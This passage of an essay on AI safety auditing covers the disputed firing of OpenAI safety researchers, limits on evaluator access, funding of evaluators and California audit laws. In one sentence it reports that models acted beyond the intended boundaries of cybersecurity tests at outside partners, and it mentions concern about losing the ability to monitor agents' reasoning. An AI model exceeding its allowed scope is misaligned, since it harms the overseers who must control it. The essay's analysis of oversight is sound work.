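Staff also have to feel safe talking to assessors. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Two of the three said OpenAI had told them it was dismissing them over their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to such organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated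 with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and denied that safety concerns played any part. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

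Both accounts involve contact with outside evaluators, but the two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may be protecting the researchers' privacy as well as its own position, but an accusation without details is hard to answer, as the Washington Metro complained when it was accused.

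Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, but acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who has seen three colleagues dismissed, at least two of them after contact with evaluators, will think carefully before volunteering anything. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revisiting the dismissals by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an assessor, protecting anyone who follows it, and letting someone outside the chain of command decide doubtful cases. An auditor could then check whether staff used the rule and what happened to them afterwards.

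### The companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. A stolen model could be used without any of its safeguards, and assessors who audit several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls may limit what a company can show.

Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two external testing partners, partly because of how the partners had set up the tests and controls. A company with that recent experience will be reluctant to give outside testers versions of its models with reduced safeguards.

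If outsiders can read every message, staff may also stop writing down their doubts, leaving an auditor with no record of them. A company facing lawsuits has to consider that anything it shows an assessor could end up in court.

These arguments are stronger for models than for records of decisions, because nobody can steal a model by reading the minutes of a release meeting or learning who approved a change to a test. Where such records do contain secrets, the auditor can read them on the company's premises and devices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues point out that firms considering a merger already use "clean teams", small groups who may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict.

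According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but an assessor will often find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept it. An outside referee with access to the withheld material would help. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes can go to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's governance. In an audit of who decides at OpenAI, the committee might have to rule on access to evidence about itself.

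### Who pays, and who else is listening

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the pilot, only covering computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. But Transluce hopes to return in 2027. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they watch what they say because they want the companies to "let us back in". Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to a report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

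One remedy is for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports this, and so does Anthropic, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A central fund was one part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. But a company could still bar an evaluator from its building even if her fee were guaranteed, so she would also need a right to enter that the company can't withdraw when it dislikes her report.

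In autumn 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The legislation includes a 12-month cooling-off rule to limit moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The rule addresses auditors who go easy on a company because they hope to work there within the next year. It is a formal criterion that anyone can check from employment dates, but it would miss an auditor who is willing to wait more than a year for the job.

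The laws specify who may audit in more detail than what an audit must examine. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit. The definition matters more for governance, because if an adequate audit means only testing models, California could have registered, independent auditors in every large developer and still not know who decides on releases. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues recommend that audits also examine incentives inside the companies. But O'Shaughnessy warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

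The federal government has relied on a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In its November post, as quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said its new assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its "safety controls". That phrase could include the rule that keeps a training lead away from the tests, or only the software that blocks dangerous requests. Since the accord isn't legally enforceable, the companies can largely choose which meaning to use.

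A government could do the auditing itself, and it would not have to please the company to get fees or access. But government testers also have superiors. The Associated Press reported that the US government's centre for testing AI models had been asked to report informally to the White House. The request may be innocent, since a president's staff have good reason to want early warning of a dangerous model. Informal reporting could also let officials influence a result before it was recorded, and the centre's organisation chart would not show it. An auditor of the centre would want to know who sees draft results first, and whether any results changed after a call from officials.
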